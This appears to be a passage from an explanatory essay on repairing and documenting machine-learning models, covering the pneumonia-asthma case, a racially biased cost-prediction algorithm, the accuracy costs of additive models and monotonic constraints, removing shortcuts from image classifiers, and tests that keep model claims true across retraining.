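In the mid-1990s, a US research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), something went wrong when one method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

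The rule matched the records. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that produced the low death rate.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have dealt with asthma in a network by removing the input, training without asthma patients, or relabeling those patients as deaths. But they rejected the networks because they could not find out what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care. The researchers chose logistic regression, in which anyone can change the weight on asthma by hand.

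Whether the model was wrong depends on its use. In a talk, Caruana (2022) called it a good model for health insurers but said it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die with the care they usually get, which the model predicts. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without that care. "Predicts the risk of death under usual care" would have been an accurate description, and doctors could have seen from it that the model doesn't predict the risk they need.

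Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input:

log-odds of death = b + f1(x1) + … + fk(xk) + selected pair terms such as f12(x1, x2)

Here b is a constant, and each f is a curve or step function that training fits to the data. SpamAssassin's total is a simple case in which each f takes only two values. A pair term lets the effect of one input depend on another, and a developer can show it as a heat map. The model for 14,199 pneumonia patients had 46 inputs and 10 pair terms, so a doctor could look through all 56 graphs.

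The graphs for asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain all showed negative contributions. The original project had not noticed the last two, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had an odd flat stretch between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no heart rates in that range. Staff had entered 0 for everyone whose heart rate they considered normal.

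### What editing the model fixes

As an invented example, suppose two patients, one of whom has asthma, both have log-odds of −1.5, or a risk of 18 percent, before the model adds its asthma term. If asthma subtracts 0.4, the patient with asthma gets a risk of 13 percent. A hospital that admits everyone above 15 percent sends that patient home. Setting the asthma term to zero restores the 18 percent, and the hospital admits both.

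The edit is exact because nothing else in the formula changes. But it only makes the model treat asthma patients like otherwise similar people without asthma. If asthma without intensive care adds 0.8 to the log-odds, their risk is 33 percent and the edited model still underestimates it. A doctor could redraw the graph to add 0.8, but that number would have to come from outside the data.

The edit also leaves the other terms unchanged. Many asthma patients wheeze or have chronic lung disease, which are also inputs to the model. If the terms for those inputs are negative for the same reason, the model will still underestimate these patients' risk. Removing asthma from the data and retraining could make this worse, because the related inputs could then take over its effect. Anyone editing the model should also check the pair terms, since zeroing the asthma graph would not remove asthma from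 them.

Accuracy on held-out patients is a poor check of the repair because those patients received the same intensive care as the patients in the training data. A correct repair should therefore make the model worse at predicting their recorded deaths. The developer can instead switch asthma from "no" to "yes" for each test patient and confirm that no score falls. This verifies that the edit works, but not that the new value is right.

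The underlying fault is that the model is trained to predict death after treatment, but the hospital needs to know the risk without treatment. Collecting better data would require doctors to withhold intensive care from some asthma patients, which Caruana (2017) considers unethical. The graphs are a good way to find such problems, but experts who edit them are using their own judgement in place of data that nobody has.

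### The health program that predicted costs

In the second case, a better training target was available. US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The product's stated goal was to predict those needs, but its developer had trained it to predict the cost of care.

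The researchers had the scores and medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one large academic hospital. The program automatically selected anyone above the 97th percentile of risk. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3 percent more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

Cost was a misleading measure of need because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Their care cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540, but they had 1.90 active illnesses against 1.20, so spending per illness was about 29 percent lower. Comparing the groups' average scores or the accuracy of their cost predictions would have missed the problem. Black patients had a slightly higher average score, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025)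 notes that such models predicted costs equally well for both groups.

Obermeyer and colleagues also confirmed the gap with laboratory results and vital signs, which showed more uncontrolled illness among Black patients with the same score. The manufacturer then confirmed it on a second dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

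Changing the description to "predicts next year's medical costs" would have made it accurate, and a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might have bought the software on that basis. But the programs were for the patients with the greatest needs, and changing only the description would have left the wrong people in them. Removing inputs would not have fixed the cause either, because the target reflected unequal spending.

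The manufacturer and the researchers therefore tried a target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic illnesses. This reduced the number of extra illnesses Black patients had, compared with White patients with the same score, by 84 percent.

A better-known figure from the study is that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, this figure comes from a different calculation, in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. It measures the size of the problem, not the effect of the new target.

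The new target counts only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients were sicker but had fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year against 4.94, so the count may still understate their needs. A developer should check the new scores against something that depends less on access to doctors, such as later emergency admissions, though no record avoids the problem entirely.

Sometimes nobody records the true outcome. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their data show only who was arrested. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that in such cases removing an input can improve predictions of the true outcome. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where police make arrests more readily. That person has probably committed fewer crimes than the other, yet a model trained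 on arrests will give them a higher score because of their neighborhood.

Removing the neighborhood from the model's inputs would help in this case, provided that crime itself depends little on where people live. But the model would become worse at predicting arrests, the only outcome the developer can test it against. The developer would have to defend the decision with an argument about how the police work.

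### What additive models and constraints cost

If a developer replaces an opaque model with an additive one, a description of how each input affects the score can be true by construction. The 2015 study seems to support the common claim that this replacement doesn't reduce accuracy, but its estimates are imprecise. On the pneumonia data, the additive model with pair terms had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for random forests, which both combine many decision trees. The test set contained only about 470 deaths, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.01. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, which would put them level with the additive model.

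On a larger task, predicting which of 100,823 patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the additive model scored 0.7833 and boosted trees scored 0.7835. But this additive model had more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues explained its predictions for three patients instead of examining every term.

The broadest recent comparison is *Rethinking GA2Ms* by Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026). They ranked an additive model with pair terms against about 30 other methods on 300 tabular datasets. It came 7th of 32 on both types of classification task and 11th of 29 at predicting numbers. They describe all three results as in the top third, but 11th of 29 is just outside it. They did not tune the model's settings, so it might do better. The model was less readable than the pneumonia model because it used every possible pair of inputs, which would mean 1,035 heat maps for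 46 inputs.

A model with few terms can still be hard to read. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the pair terms learned by popular methods are often so irregular that experts can't check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each pair term to a simple hill-like shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pair terms, but the simpler shapes made it slightly less accurate than other additive models with pair terms.

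*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviews published comparisons and calls the loss of accuracy modest for many uses with tabular data. That is more defensible than claiming no loss. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models do worse when the outcome depends on many inputs in combination. An extreme case is an outcome that depends on whether an odd number of three switches is on. Knowing the state of only one or two switches doesn't help predict the outcome, so an additive model with pair terms can only guess.

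A monotonic constraint is a smaller change. It forces the score to move in only one direction as an input rises:

if x ≤ x′, then score(x, other inputs) ≤ score(x′, other inputs)

With a monotonic constraint on debt, a lender can truthfully say that higher debt never lowers an applicant's estimated risk. The constraint doesn't determine how much debt counts, and a model that ignored debt would satisfy it. Constraints are useful where data are scarce. The pneumonia model's predicted risk fell above age 100, probably because there were so few patients that old, and in a 2022 talk Caruana proposed a monotonic constraint to correct it. A constraint on asthma would most likely have flattened the asthma term to zero and let training adjust the other terms.

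Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured the cost on five credit datasets with three programs for training boosted trees. These are the ranges across the programs for the two extreme datasets, where a positive number is a loss:

| Dataset | Inputs constrained | Relative loss of AUC | Relative loss on a measure for rare cases | Relative rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
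| Lending Club loans | 3 of 8 | 0 to 0.1% | −0.1 to 0.6% | −0.2 to 0.1% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 41 of 64 | 2.0 to 2.9% | 13.6 to 16.4% | 12.7 to 13.0% |

Koklev's conclusion that well-chosen constraints often reduce performance only slightly, particularly with large datasets, is right for AUC. But the constraints made the classifier substantially worse at finding the 4.7 percent of Polish companies that went bankrupt, and reporting only AUC would have hidden most of this loss. Too many constraints, or some in the wrong direction, could explain it, so it would be sensible to add them one at a time and measure the effect of each.

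### Retraining a neural network to drop a shortcut

Additive models are of little use for photographs because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. If an image classifier relies on a shortcut, developers usually have to change its training data. They can edit the pictures so that the shortcut no longer correlates with the label, for example by pasting birds onto random backgrounds, and then retrain the network.

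This can cause new errors when there are several shortcuts. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained networks to tell water birds from land birds in pictures with two shortcuts. The background matched the type of bird in 95 percent of training pictures, and a watermark matched it in 90 percent. The original network was right on 98.9 percent of ordinary test pictures but on only 66.5 percent of those in its worst group, the combination of cues with the lowest accuracy.

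When Alavi randomized only the backgrounds, accuracy on the worst group rose to 93.4 percent, but accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3 to 93.5 percent. Randomizing only the watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 percent on pictures where only the background was misleading. Randomizing both raised accuracy on the worst group to 98.2 percent.

Alavi explains this with a simple additive rule. Suppose that the bird itself adds 3 points towards the correct answer, while the background adds or subtracts 4 and the watermark adds or subtracts 2. The network is right when the total is positive:

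| Misleading cue | Original network | Without the watermark | Without the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Watermark only | 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Both | 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

Without the watermark, the network misclassifies pictures with a misleading background, although it relies on the background no more than before. The watermark had happened to correct those errors. Removing the stronger shortcut first avoids the problem in this example.

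When one shortcut is removed, a network may also rely more on the one that remains. Alavi's theory rules this out by assuming that the cues are related only through the label, but real cues often overlap, as words and faces did in the interview model. *MiMu* (2025) reports that networks relied less on the background when the training pictures also had a watermark, which suggests that removing one of these cues could make a network rely more on the other.

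The losses can be large. In another of Alavi's experiments, a network had to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight planted shortcuts. Removing four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 percentage points on pictures in which only some of the other four were misleading. On UrbanCars, an existing set of composite car pictures, an established method that gives extra weight to misclassified examples closed the accuracy gap caused by misleading backgrounds. But it widened the gap caused by misleading objects beside the car to 16.4 percentage points.

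Developers may not know how many shortcuts a classifier uses. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that shortcuts are hard to identify without labels for the suspected cue in each picture. A test that changes one cue at a time and counts changed verdicts can miss every shortcut, because the other shortcuts keep the verdict the same. With eight shortcuts, such a test found none in three of Alavi's five runs, while measuring changes in the network's score found all eight. Testers should therefore record scores as well as verdicts.

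The edits also need checking. When 5 percent of the pictures with new backgrounds also had the wrong type of bird pasted in, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4 to 63.4 percent. Most of Alavi's best results relied on exact edits, which were possible because the pictures had been assembled from separate parts. With edits made by an image generator, accuracy on the worst group in the bird experiment reached only 78.9 percent. On a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, generated edits did not help. After retraining on edited pictures, the developer should publish accuracy for each combination of cues, because average accuracy can rise while accuracy for some groups falls.

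### Keeping descriptions true

Retraining can undo a repair. If someone sets the asthma term to zero by hand and the hospital later trains the model on new patients, the negative term will return unless the training procedure includes the edit. Caruana and colleagues also warn that adding or removing inputs and retraining would change the graphs of the remaining inputs.

Each claim therefore needs a model version and a test that runs at every retraining. For the two medical models, the records might look like this, with invented versions and tolerances:

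| Claim | Model version | Test at every retraining | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Having asthma never lowers the risk score" | Pneumonia model 3.1 | Switch asthma from "no" to "yes" for every test patient | Any score falls |
| "Patients at the cutoff are about equally ill, whatever their race" | Care program model 7.0 | Compare chronic illnesses by race among patients near the cutoff | A difference of more than 5 percent |

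The asthma test can use the same patients every time, because it only compares the model with itself. The test at the cutoff needs recent patients, because spending and diagnosis change over time. Neither group of patients should be in the training data.

Some tests will fail by chance. If a developer tests 20 claims after each retraining, and each test has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, at least one will fail in 64 percent of retrainings. Staff who see that many false alarms will start to ignore them. For measured quantities, a wider tolerance or a repeat test on a second sample reduces false alarms.

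The tests should run on the copy that customers receive. In late 2009, a test of SpamAssassin's date rule would have passed on the development code but still failed on users' copies. If the released version fails a test and the result is confirmed, the developer can keep the previous model in service or publish a new description with the new model. If the new model is already in use, the developer should remove the old claim from the documentation the same day, even if nobody yet knows what should replace it.
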